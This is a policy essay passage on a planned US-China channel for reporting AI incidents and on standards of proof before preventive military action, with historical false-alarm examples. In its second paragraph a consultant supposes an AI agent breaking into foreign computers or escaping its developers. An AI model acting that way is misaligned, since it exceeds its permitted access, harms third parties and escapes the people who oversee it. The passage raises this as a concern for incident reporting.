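On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the channel in almost the same words but do not define an incident. Earlier attempts had gone badly. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI and turned to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). But that November the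 two countries agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country might trigger a call between the two governments. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Otherwise, Washington might learn from Beijing that an American agent had escaped.

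Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the wider talks were meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports. These details matter because a warning may not reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket launch, but the notice did not reach Russia's radar crews, and President Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase activated.

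Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That requirement can be met under any standard of proof, however low, and people approved the strike on the school in Minab.

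A state asked to accept an inspection may lie or use the warning to hide evidence, but its response can still be informative. Suppose a government is 50% sure that a rival has a dangerous project, and that 90% of guilty states and 50% of innocent ones would refuse an inspection. A refusal would raise the estimate only to 64%, while agreement would lower it to 17%. Refusal is therefore weak evidence of guilt and should not shift the burden of proof to the suspect.

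### Secrecy and lack of time

Governments often say, sometimes correctly, that they cannot make evidence public without losing its source. They can still show it to allies, to legislators with security clearance, or to a panel of officials from outside the agency that collected it. They can also publish their probability estimate, their main assumptions and the alternatives they rejected without naming the informant. Before a preventive strike, they can look for evidence they can release, such as commercial satellite images. If a government still publishes nothing, other states are entitled to give its accusation less weight.

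Secrecy also makes mistakes more likely. Berger's small planning group in 1998 may have left out people who knew that al-Shifa made medicines. Including a few cleared reviewers with the right expertise adds some risk of a leak, but a mistaken attack usually does enough harm to justify that risk.

Lack of time is a weak objection to requiring strict proof for preventive action, because the feared harm is by definition not imminent. A government that fears losing its chance to attack should estimate how likely that is and weigh that risk against the value of checking the intelligence again.

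When an attack may really be hours away, a government can take protective steps that need little proof, such as closing an airport gate, disconnecting a network or dispersing its aircraft. These steps do little harm if the alarm is false, so H is small and so is the threshold. They also allow time for another check before anyone uses force. Where no such protection exists, a state may have to act on weaker evidence. It can prepare by deciding in peacetime who must review the case, which sources count as independent and whom to call in the other government.
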